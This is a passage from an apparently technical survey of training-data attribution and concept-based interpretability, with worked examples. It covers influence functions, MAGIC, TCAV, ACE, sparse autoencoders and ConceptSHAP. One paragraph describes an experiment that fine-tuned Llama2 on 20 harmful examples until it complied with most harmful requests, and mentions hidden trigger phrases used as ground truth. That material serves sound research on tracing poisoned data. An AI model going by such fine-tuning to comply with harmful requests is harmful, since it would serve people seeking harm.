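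At ε = 0 the minimum is at θ₀, because the two penalties are zero there and can't be negative. Bae and colleagues call the minimising weights, as a function of ε, the proximal Bregman response function. They prove that the damped Gauss–Newton influence is exactly this response when the network is linearised around θ₀. The influence therefore estimates how the current model would change if we made example i count less while keeping the model's other outputs and its weights close to their current values.

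For our duplicate pair, this question has the same answer as the one about deletion at fixed weights. With θ₀ = 2/3, δ = 0.5 and ε = −½, the minimum is again θ = 1/2. The answers agree because the loss is quadratic and θ₀ is its exact minimum. A deep network retrained from scratch can end up with quite different weights, so the two questions can then have different answers.

This reply explains why an accurately computed influence function can still score low on a retraining test, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know what retraining would do. The distinction matters for reading recent results because some researchers have adopted the new reference. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges estimates of group influence against the proximal Bregman response instead of retrained models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped score as exact for that response. In *Studying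 Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters and compared their fast approximation with slower iterative methods. Such checks show that the calculation is accurate, but they don't show what retraining would do.

The reply concerns influence functions only. Representer values divide up a logit, and their derivation involves no change in any example's weight.

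### Differentiating through the whole training run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, estimates the effect of retraining much more accurately. It gives every training example a weight, treats the whole training run as a function of these weights, and computes the exact derivative of the final output with respect to them. It works backwards through the training steps with the chain rule and adds up what each example's weight contributed at each step. It does not assume that training reached a stationary point or that the loss is convex.

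Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing a random 1% of the training data. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, its linear datamodelling score was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were right in size as well as order.

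These figures measure predictions of how one particular model would have turned out with different training data. Ilyas and Engstrom hold fixed everything random in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Most other methods aim to predict the average over many new training runs, so they score lower partly because they miss variation they were not designed to capture. MAGIC still shows that attribution can be nearly exact in a deep network when the randomness is held fixed.

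The exact derivative still gives only a linear estimate of the effect of removing an example. For the duplicate pair, the derivative at full weight is 1/9, as computed earlier, while the true fall at fixed weights is 1/6. Ilyas and Engstrom find the same kind of error, and their estimates become less accurate as they remove more of the data, up to 20%. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of the examples have regular effects, and many standard procedures aren't. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

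The main obstacle is that each test input takes three to five times as much computing as training the model once. On CIFAR-10, that is 15 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, so 50 test images would take more than 12 hours. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the derivatives for many test inputs together. Ilyas and Engstrom didn't include representer points in their comparison, so we don't know how representer points would score on this test.

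### What the tests on language models measure

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b and compared three gradient-based methods with RepSim, which ranks training examples by how closely their activations inside the model resemble those of the test input.

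In one experiment, Llama2 was fine-tuned on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. The model was then given harmful requests to test whether the training example each method ranked first was one of the 20. It was 97.7% of the time for RepSim and 7.3% for the best gradient method. On Mistral, RepSim's top choice was right 96% of the time, but its first 20 places contained only 16% of the harmful examples, not much more than the 10 to 11% for the gradient methods.

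This experiment gives some evidence of what removing examples would change. Llama2 complied with 90% of harmful requests after training on the mixture, but with fewer than 1% after training on harmless data alone, so the 20 examples mattered as a group. We still don't know which of them mattered for a particular answer. In the other experiments, Li and colleagues assume that the most influential examples are those with the same class or the same hidden trigger phrase as the test input, which favours a method based on resemblance. They also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected, and RepSim's selection gave better accuracy on two of three tasks. This shows that the examples were useful for learning the task, but not what removing them would change.

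Li and colleagues offer several explanations for the failures. One is that damping makes the inverse Hessian almost a multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces influence functions to plain gradient products. Whether this happens depends on the size of the damping. If the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 10 in some direction and the damping is 0.1, the damped inverse there is about 0.1, while the identity approximation gives 10. Another is that training may not have converged. They also point out that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama2's weights the same distance, 0.13, but affected its behaviour very differently. But influence functions use the direction of the change as well as its length, so equal distances don't show that they must fail. Vitel and Chhabra add that Li and colleagues averaged over all layers, and that better choices of layer and voting might improve the results.

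RepSim is close to one of the two factors in a representer value. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, implement it as the inner product of final-layer activations at the last token, which corresponds to a_i·a_t but leaves out the coefficient α_i. RepSim's success therefore suggests that last-layer similarity can find related examples in a large language model. It doesn't show that representer points would find them, since a few large coefficients can override the similarity.

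Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods on seven language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's activations, separate text-embedding models or word overlap. Methods that used the same kind of information often agreed to some extent, while methods that used different kinds mostly ranked the training examples differently. The pattern was similar across models. These results show that we can't save compute by using activation similarity in place of gradients, though we would need to retrain the models to tell which ranking is right.

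Schoenegger and Roth found that the average rank correlation between plain gradient similarity and influence functions was close to zero, yet they could predict from one method's scores which of two examples the other would rank higher. They fit a separate predictor for each test input, and such a predictor can learn to reverse the order, so a perfectly reversed ranking would count as perfectly predictable. The two methods may therefore agree on some test inputs and give opposite rankings on others. Someone choosing which examples to delete could not treat them as interchangeable.

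Results also vary with the task. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, covers choosing training data, filtering toxic or biased text, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best on every task, and simple baselines that don't attempt attribution were sometimes good enough. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They updated a small model once on the top-ranked training passage and measured how much the probability of a generated sentence changed. On Wikipedia text, the passage chosen by BM25, a standard keyword search formula, changed it by 159%, compared with 134% for their own method and 4% for TrackStar, a gradient method.

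Berdoz and colleagues also ran a deletion test on a small GPT-2-style model trained on literary texts. They removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages, at most 0.6% of the training set, and retrained from scratch. Removing the passages ranked highest by their own method raised the loss on the generated sentences the most, ahead of BM25 and TrackStar. They had the resources to do this for only four test samples, and they did not test representer points.

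## What a concept is inside a network and how it is found

A concept is harder to identify than a training example, which is an item in a dataset, because researchers use the word "concept" for three different things. It can mean a property that people judge present or absent in an input, such as stripes, a direction or single unit in the network's activations, or the name someone gives to that direction.

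### Property, direction and name

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function c from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between are degrees of presence. They define an extractor e as a function from activations to the same range. Its output e(a(x)) also depends only on the input x, so we can compare it with people's judgements about stripes.

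An extractor first uses a probe to compute a representation of the concept from the activations, then uses a second function to turn that representation into a number between 0 and 1. The representation can be a single number, such as the inner product of the activations with a concept vector, or a map with one number for each region of an image.

This definition allows any function with the right range, even one nobody could describe. Kůr and colleagues therefore treat a concept's meaning as something to evaluate separately. Anyone who names a direction claims that its extractor agrees with a property people recognise, and that claim can be wrong even if the network relies on the direction. For example, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, derived a concept vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three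 were pinstripes, so the direction labelled "CEO" may have more to do with suits and ties than with CEOs.

### Testing a concept that someone has chosen

Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". It measures whether a chosen concept, such as "striped", affects a class, such as "zebra":

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
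2. Run both sets through the network and record their activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector v has length 1, stands at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.
4. For each zebra picture, compute the directional derivative of the zebra logit, ∇H(a(x))·v. This is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along v.
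5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

The last step, a t-test, is necessary because even two random sets of pictures produce a vector. In one layer, the test ruled out a high score for "dotted" in zebras. But with 500 runs, it can detect very small differences. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 counts as significant, so passing the test doesn't mean a concept is important.

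*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encoding a concept and using it. The accuracy of the linear classifier in step 3 shows whether the layer encodes the concept, and the derivatives in step 4 show whether the prediction responds to it.

### Four neckties

Suppose we have four pictures of neckties and a layer with two activations. The striped ties have activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the plain ones have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The line a₁ + a₂ = 2 separates the two groups with the widest margin, so the concept vector is v = (1, 1)/√2. Subtracting the average activations of the plain ties from those of the striped ones gives the same direction here. *ConEx* (2026) uses this difference of averages instead of a classifier.

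Suppose also that the head computes the necktie logit as 3a₁ − a₂². Its gradient is (3, −2a₂), so the derivative along v is (3 − 2a₂)/√2.

| Picture | Activations | Logit | Derivative along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped tie 1 | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.71 |
| Striped tie 2 | (1, 2) | −1 | −0.71 |
| Plain tie 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 2.12 |
| Plain tie 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.71 |

The derivative is positive for three of the four pictures, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The size of the derivatives does not affect the score, although one is three times as large as the others.

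With a linear head, the derivative would be θ·v for every picture, so the score for any one concept vector could only be 0 or 1. The layer that representer points use always has a linear head. If θ = (1, −1), the derivative is exactly zero. Tilting v slightly towards the first activation then gives a score of 1, and tilting it the other way gives 0. Schnoor and colleagues point out that adding example pictures doesn't solve this problem, because the score can keep jumping even as the vector settles. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve on which a derivative near zero counts as about one half. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept activation vectors* that the vector itself can also depend heavily on the pictures chosen as examples without the concept.

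Yeh and colleagues object that TCAV can miss concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose a logit is c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, which is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present and 0 otherwise. Half the pictures in the class contain only the first concept, and the other half only the second. The derivative with respect to c₁ is 1 − 2c₂, which is 1 for the first half and −1 for the second. The TCAV score is therefore 0.5, and the first concept would fail the t-test even though every prediction depends on it.

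Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a setting where they could check its answers. They trained four networks on pictures with captions, making the captions wrong at different rates, and tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that still did well must have relied on the image. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and for cucumbers the balance varied between networks. The TCAV scores closely matched both results. Fifty people who saw heat maps instead of TCAV scores correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

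### Clusters of image segments

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which looks for concepts in the images of a class without concept labels.

ACE cuts 50 pictures of the class into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes each segment, runs it through the network and records the activations. The k-means algorithm then sorts the segments into 25 clusters, choosing centres to keep small the squared distances between segments and their nearest centre. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre, drops clusters that are too small or come from too few pictures, and ranks the rest by TCAV score.

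The clusters have no names until people look at them. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe each cluster in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", which are different properties. In another test, participants correctly picked the one segment out of six that didn't belong 99% of the time. People can therefore see that segments belong together without agreeing on what they have in common.

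ACE can find concepts a person might not think to test. For basketball pictures, it ranked the players' jerseys above the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers inspected contained a jersey. ACE can also return what looks like one concept several times, such as wavy, calm and shiny water. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these differently or ACE should have merged them.

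### Concepts that add up

Each segment belongs to only one cluster, even if it shows two things. Non-negative matrix factorisation instead describes activations as sums of concepts. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) use it in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, a method known as ICE. They collect activations in a matrix V, with one row for each position in each picture, and look for two smaller matrices that minimise

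‖V − SP‖,

where S and P have no negative entries. The rows of P are the concept vectors, and S contains the amount of each concept at each position. For a new picture, ICE keeps P fixed and computes only the amounts.

For example, the concept vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) exactly rebuild three rows of activations, (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 2). The third row is the first concept vector plus twice the second. If the head is linear with θ = (1, 1, −1), the concepts have weights of 2 and −1, so they contribute 2 and −2 to the third row's logit of 0. With a linear head, ICE can always split a logit this way, apart from the bias and the factorisation's reconstruction error.

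Zhang and colleagues compared this non-negative factorisation with k-means and with principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative entries. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, non-negative factorisation was a close second, and k-means was last. In a study with 157 participants, however, PCA's concepts were the hardest to recognise. Each participant saw a picture with one concept highlighted and had to choose the matching concept from five sets of example pictures. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, participants chose correctly 74% of the time with non-negative factorisation, 66% with k-means and 38% with PCA. The advantage of non-negative factorisation over k-means was statistically reliable for only one of the three networks tested.

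The participants also named the concepts in one or two words of their own. On two of the three networks, the methods didn't differ reliably in how similar these names were. A method can therefore make concepts easier to recognise without making people agree on a name.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) factorises the activations of image crops in the same way. It selects pictures by the network's prediction instead of the correct label, so its explanations also cover the network's mistakes. If a concept seems to mix several things, it takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of that concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. To measure importance, it multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1 and computes how much of the variation in the output involves each concept. This measure includes interactions between concepts, so it can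 detect the combined concepts that TCAV misses.

Fel and colleagues give the example of a network that classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. They identify the two most influential concepts as "dirt" and "ski pants", since people often wear ski pants to shovel snow. The researchers chose these names themselves, because the factorisation produced only directions and crops. Someone else might have called the second concept "bulky trousers", which would make the mistake look less strange. The directions aren't fixed either, because different pairs of matrices can often rebuild the same activations equally well.

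### Sparse autoencoders

A language model may represent more concepts than a layer has activations. It could do so by giving concepts directions that aren't at right angles, as long as only a few concepts occur at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network, trained separately, that computes

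z = ReLU(Ma + b)

from the activations a and rebuilds them as â = Mᵀz. The rows of M are the concept vectors, and there can be more of them than activations. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + γ Σ|z_k|,

where the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second favours using few directions. Each row of M has a fixed length. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the rows longer and the entries of z smaller.

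Suppose the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the activations are (1, 1). The first two directions together can rebuild the activations with entries of 1 and 1, at a penalty of 2γ. The third can rebuild them alone with an entry of 1.41, at a lower penalty. The penalty therefore favors giving a combination its own direction if the two activations often rise together.

The penalty also makes the remaining entries too small. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe alternatives such as TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries, and JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each direction. They stress that the objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and that a description of a direction is a hypothesis to test. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable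 Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the basic design with the same two-part loss.

An autoencoder can have thousands of directions, so Cunningham and colleagues use another language model, GPT-4, to name them. GPT-4 receives texts that activate a direction and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict how active the direction is on other texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Among the first five directions in one layer, the description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one about the letter W scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" sounds plausible but scored −0.11, so it did not help predict the activations.

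A name can also be too broad. One direction was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the logit for a following "s", as in "let's". But it wasn't active on every apostrophe, and other directions covered contractions such as "we'll" and "don't". So we can't conclude that a text has no apostrophe when the first direction is inactive.

### Are the concepts enough?

The two striped ties have the same inner product with the concept vector, 2.12, but their logits are 5 and −1. Someone who knows only how striped each tie is can't recover the prediction, even though the concept's TCAV score is 0.75. Yeh and colleagues point out that even ten concepts with high TCAV scores may be far from sufficient to explain the predictions.

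Ghorbani and colleagues tested something similar by showing the network only the segments belonging to a class's five most important concepts. Its accuracy reached about 80% of the original. But the segments also contain details unrelated to the concepts, and the network may have used those too.

Factorisation and sparse autoencoders minimise the error in the rebuilt activations, but even a small error can change the prediction if the head is sensitive to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked separately whether the rebuilt activations led to the same predictions. The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues instead measures how much of the network's accuracy can be recovered from the concept scores alone.

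## The completeness score and ConceptSHAP

Yeh and colleagues use the completeness score, η, both to judge a given set of concepts and to search for a better one.

### From activations to a score

The method treats an input as a set of parts. In a late layer of VGG-16, for example, the activations form a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Each position responds to a 164 × 164 pixel square of a 224 × 224 pixel image, so the image has 49 overlapping parts. In a text, a part can be ten consecutive words. If a layer doesn't keep the parts separate, the whole input counts as one part.

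Given m concept vectors of length 1, the calculation has five steps:

1. Scale each part's activations to length 1 and take their inner product with every concept vector.
2. Set every inner product below a threshold β to zero, because a low value means only that the part doesn't resemble the concept.
3. Scale the m numbers for each part to length 1. The numbers for all the parts together are the input's concept scores.
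4. Train a map g that turns the concept scores back into a full set of activations. Yeh and colleagues use a small network with two layers and 500 hidden units.
5. Run the model's own head, H, on these activations and measure how often its top class is the correct label on held-out data.

The completeness score is then

η = (accuracy from concept scores − chance)/(model accuracy − chance),

where the definition takes the best possible g. Suppose a model distinguishes 50 classes, so that chance is 0.02, and its accuracy is 0.90. If the concept scores give an accuracy of 0.80, then η = 0.78/0.88 = 0.886.

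The concept scores preserve the proportions between the concepts that pass the threshold β, but not their overall strength. For example, if a part has activations (2, 2, 1) and the concept vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), dividing the activations by their length, 3, gives inner products of 0.67 and 0.33. With β = 0.2 both remain, and scaling them to length 1 gives scores of 0.89 and 0.45. With β = 0.4 only the first remains, and the scores are 1 and 0. If there is only one concept, its score is 1 wherever the inner product passes the threshold and 0 everywhere else.

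Yeh and colleagues define chance as the accuracy of random prediction, which can inflate the completeness score when some classes are more common than others. If 90% of the pictures show no zebra, always answering "no" is right 90% of the time. With chance set at 0.5 and a perfect model, an empty set of concepts would score (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. It would be safer to define chance as the best accuracy possible without looking at the input, which gives the empty set a score of zero.

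The score can also be low because training did not find the best g, or because 500 hidden units are too few to express it. One of the paper's reviewers listed other choices that affect the result, including the layer, the threshold and the number of concepts. Yeh and colleagues advise starting at the layer nearest the output and moving back until the user is happy with the concepts. The reviewer objected that this criterion is very subjective.

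### Why the head stays fixed

Yeh and colleagues give two reasons for sending the concept scores through H instead of training a new classifier on them. The completeness score then takes the model's own structure and weights into account, and training is faster because only g has to be learned.

The first reason depends on g being limited. If g could be any function, it could map the concept scores to the activations of a typical training image of the most likely class. The head would then return that class, so the accuracy would be the same as with the best new classifier. Any head that can produce every class would therefore give the same η. In practice g has 500 hidden units, so the head has some influence, but we don't know how much.

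The simplest case shows the same thing. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, consider one yes-or-no concept c and a model f that outputs +1 or −1. They count agreement with the model's outputs instead of the labels, and prove that the best accuracy from the concept is

½ + ½ Σ |E[f | c]| P(c),

where the sum runs over the two values of c, and E[f | c] is the model's average output for that value. Suppose half the pictures contain stripes, and the model answers "zebra" for 80% of these and for 10% of the others. The average outputs are 0.6 and −0.8, so the best accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.85. This is the accuracy of answering "zebra" exactly when there are stripes. The formula requires no g and doesn't involve the head.

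*PiCo* (2026), which looks for physical concepts in models of satellite data, fits a second classifier to the concepts alone. Its importance scores therefore describe that classifier, which may use the concepts differently than the original model does.

### Concepts that count only together

Yeh and colleagues motivate the score with a model whose concepts are useless unless all of them are known. The model receives m independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1. Each bit is a concept. If we know all but one of the bits, the missing bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it changes the output. Our accuracy is then 0.5, the same as chance, so any m − 1 of the concepts have η = 0, while all m together have η = 1.

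As the earlier example with two concepts showed, TCAV scores can miss such concepts. The XOR of m bits equals

½[1 − (1 − 2c₁)(1 − 2c₂)…(1 − 2c_m)],

and its derivative with respect to c₁ is (1 − 2c₂)…(1 − 2c_m). This product is 1 or −1 equally often within the class, so the TCAV score is again 0.5. Averaging the size of the derivative instead of counting its sign would show that the concept matters, although not that the concepts are sufficient only together.

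*Concept Gradient* (2022) extends TCAV to concepts that are nonlinear functions of the activations. This doesn't help with XOR, where the concepts are already linear and the difficulty is how the model combines them. A derivative can also have a misleading sign. In *Cause and Effect* (2021), a network learned from captioned pictures in which the caption "cat" and the class "dog" were inconsistent by design. Yet the derivative of the dog class along the caption's concept vector was positive for every picture in the sample.

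Feng and colleagues describe the difference between the two measures as the difference between necessity and sufficiency. They define necessity as how consistently the concept is present when the model predicts the class, and they show that an averaged form of TCAV approximates this under strict conditions on the last layer. A single bit of the XOR is present in only half the class, so it isn't necessary in this sense, even though the prediction depends on its value.

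A reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper called the XOR example pathological because a subset of concepts usually gives partial information. The reviewer also pointed out that such concepts would be hard to discover automatically. If m − 1 correct concepts score no better than none, the score cannot guide a search that improves the concepts step by step.

### Searching for a complete set

The search adjusts the concept vectors and g together by gradient descent. Accuracy can't serve as the objective, because it changes in jumps. Yeh and colleagues instead maximise the average logarithm of the probability that the head gives the correct label, plus a term R that is meant to make the concepts easier to interpret:

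R = λ₁ × (average of a·c_k over each concept's K nearest parts) − λ₂ × (average of c_j·c_k over all pairs of concepts).

Here a is the activation vector of one part. The first average pulls each concept vector towards the parts that already resemble it most, so that its closest examples look alike. The second pushes the concept vectors apart. K is half the average number of training images per class, or about 269 for the 26,905 animal photographs in 50 classes.

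The second average does little to prevent duplicates when there are many concepts. With 70 concepts and λ₂ = 10, the settings for the animal photographs, one identical pair lowers the objective by only 10 × 2/(70 × 69) = 0.004 compared with a pair at right angles. Yeh and colleagues found duplicates there and removed one vector from every pair with an inner product above 0.95, which left 53 concepts.

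Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing large values of λ₁ and λ₂ that still keep completeness high, usually above 0.95. Completeness stayed above 0.93 on their synthetic images when either value varied between 0.05 and 0.3, and above 0.9 on the animal photographs for values between 2 and 20.

The ConceptSHAP paper compares its objective to a topic model, a statistical model in which each part of a document belongs to a topic and the topics determine the label. The concepts correspond to the topics. The comparison requires replacing the possible assignments of parts to concepts with their average. A reviewer considered this approximation "extremely poor" unless the assignments vary little.

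The search is also related to PCA. An earlier abstract of the paper gave two definitions of completeness, both of which led to PCA under certain assumptions. In the later version, Yeh and colleagues keep one definition and prove that PCA's directions maximise a squared-error form of it under conditions they call extremely stringent. One condition is that the head preserves the distances between activations, which a deep head may not do.

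### Dividing the score among the concepts

The completeness score belongs to a whole set, so we need a way to measure each concept's contribution. Suppose two concepts have η = 0.5 and η = 0.3 on their own and η = 0.9 together. If we credit each concept with the score it has on its own, the total is 0.8, which is less than 0.9. If we credit each with the drop in η when it is removed from the pair, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, and their total of 1.0 is more than 0.9.

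The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1953, for dividing the winnings of a group of players. Add the players one at a time, record how much each raises the total on arrival, and average over all possible orders. ConceptSHAP applies this to the completeness score. For a concept i in a set C of m concepts, the value is

s_i = Σ [|S|!(m − |S| − 1)!/m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)],

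where the sum runs over every subset S of the other concepts and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The factor in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before i.

In the example, the two concepts can be added in two orders. The first concept adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.55. The second concept adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.9. In the XOR example, only the last concept in the order adds anything. Each concept is last in 1/m of the orders, so its value is 1/m.

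ConceptSHAP is the only way of dividing the score that satisfies four axioms:

- Additivity: the values sum to the completeness of the whole set. Yeh and colleagues call this "efficiency".
- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every subset of the others get the same value.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything gets zero.
- Linearity: if we combine two completeness scores in a weighted sum, each concept's values combine in the same way. Yeh and colleagues call this "additivity".

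The first axiom also requires the empty set to have a score of zero. Otherwise the values sum to the full set's score minus the empty set's.

These axioms don't prevent duplicates from skewing the ranking. Suppose we add an exact copy of the first concept to the example. The copy adds no information, so η is still 0.5 for the two copies and 0.9 for all three concepts. But the copies split their credit and get 0.27 each, while the second concept rises slightly to 0.37 and moves to the top. A reader would conclude that the second concept matters most, although the first has more to contribute. It is therefore important to remove duplicates before ranking the concepts, and near-duplicates below the 0.95 limit may still distort the order.

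The main practical difficulty is the number of subsets. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a Shapley value as a weighted average over 2^(m−1) submodels. Across all m concepts there are 2^m subsets to score, and strictly speaking each needs its own best g. Four concepts give 16 subsets, and 53 give about 9 quadrillion. Yeh and colleagues therefore use KernelSHAP, which evaluates a sample of subsets and estimates the values by weighted regression (*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, 2026). Finding the concepts and their ConceptSHAP values took about three hours for the animal photographs on one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, and less than 20 minutes for each of their other two datasets.

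### Importance for one class

A concept can matter for squirrels and be irrelevant to whales. Yeh and colleagues therefore define a completeness score for each class j:

η_j = (accuracy from concept scores on class j − chance for class j)/(model accuracy − chance).

The map g is the one already fitted for all classes, and the denominator also covers all classes. As a result, the average of the η_j, weighted by class size, equals η. The Shapley values of η_j are the per-class ConceptSHAP values, and by linearity their weighted average is the overall ConceptSHAP value.

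The shared denominator makes classes hard to compare. In the earlier example, with a model accuracy of 0.90 and chance of 0.02, suppose the model recognises only 60% of weasels and the concept scores give the same 60%. The concepts preserve all of the model's accuracy on weasels, but η_j is only 0.58/0.88 = 0.66. For an easy class with 95% accuracy from the concepts, η_j is 0.93/0.88 = 1.06. A low value can therefore mean that the model itself does badly on the class. Comparing concepts within one class avoids this problem.

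### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues tested whether the search finds the right concepts by making images for which they knew the right concepts in advance. Each image contained a random subset of 15 shapes, in random colours and positions, and had 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was the XOR of the second and third shapes, and another recorded whether the third was present. A five-layer network trained on 48,000 images reached an accuracy of 0.999.

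Each method then returned five concepts. Twenty graduate students each saw the results of two methods, so eight people judged each method. For each concept, the students looked at the ten closest images and chose the shape those images shared. The alignment score measures the same thing without human judges, by testing how accurately each concept vector detects its shape.

| Method | Correct shapes found, of 5 | Alignment score |
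|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE | 3.0 | 0.741 |

Among the other methods, ACE returned the same shape more than once, one of PCA's concepts mixed two shapes, and k-means picked out an irrelevant shape. The result is good evidence that searching for completeness finds relevant concepts when a small, known set exists. But the researchers asked for exactly as many concepts as there were relevant shapes, a number nobody could know for a real dataset. The test also didn't include the problem that the reviewer saw in XOR. Each of the five shapes also affects at least one label in a simpler way, so the search could find it without solving an XOR first.

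For the animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues used Inception-V3, an image classifier with an accuracy of 0.9 on 2,965 held-out pictures. Their concepts were more complete than those of the other methods. Completeness was much lower when they removed the likelihood term from the objective and kept only R. Besides the grass and the heads described earlier, the concepts included a wolf-like face in two colours, views of sky or sea, and a grey background resembling asphalt. Several of these describe the setting rather than the animal, which suggests that the network partly recognises animals by where people photograph them, although someone chose the concept names by looking at the closest patches.

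One reviewer asked for a user study on real photographs, and the published paper includes one. Ten people saw four patches for a concept and picked a fifth from three options taken from the same class. They were right 73% of the time for Yeh and colleagues' concepts, 60% for k-means and 27% for PCA, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Each figure comes from only 30 answers about three concepts. Yeh and colleagues' concepts got four more correct answers than k-means, too small a difference to show which method's concepts are easier to recognise.

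The third experiment used a four-layer network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which means an accuracy of about 0.89 if chance is 0.5. This is an easier target than distinguishing 50 kinds of animal, because the concepts need to preserve only one distinction.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether phrases close to a concept affect the predictions. They added five such phrases to the end of every test review and measured the average score for "positive", which was 0.516 before the change.

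| Concept | Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average score after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, life | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Adding five random sentences changed the average only to 0.498, so the length of the added text doesn't explain the effect. Yeh and colleagues added this control after a reviewer asked for one. The experiment shows that the network responds to such phrases, but "awful" and "excellent" would probably have changed the predictions no matter which method had selected them.

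Concept 2 has a higher ConceptSHAP value than concept 1, but its phrases lowered the average by only 0.152, compared with 0.413 for concept 1's phrases. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 detects mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. This is possible because ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept adds to accuracy across the dataset, and a concept can add a lot by deciding close cases. We therefore can't infer from a high value how far the output would move if we strengthened the concept.

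The four ConceptSHAP values sum to 0.90, although additivity requires 0.97. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which could come from the approximation, from training some of the maps g better than others, or from the empty set scoring above zero.

### How later work has used the score

The simplest use of the score is to decide whether a set needs more concepts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends that people who label concepts by hand for TCAV check the score and label more concepts if it is too low.

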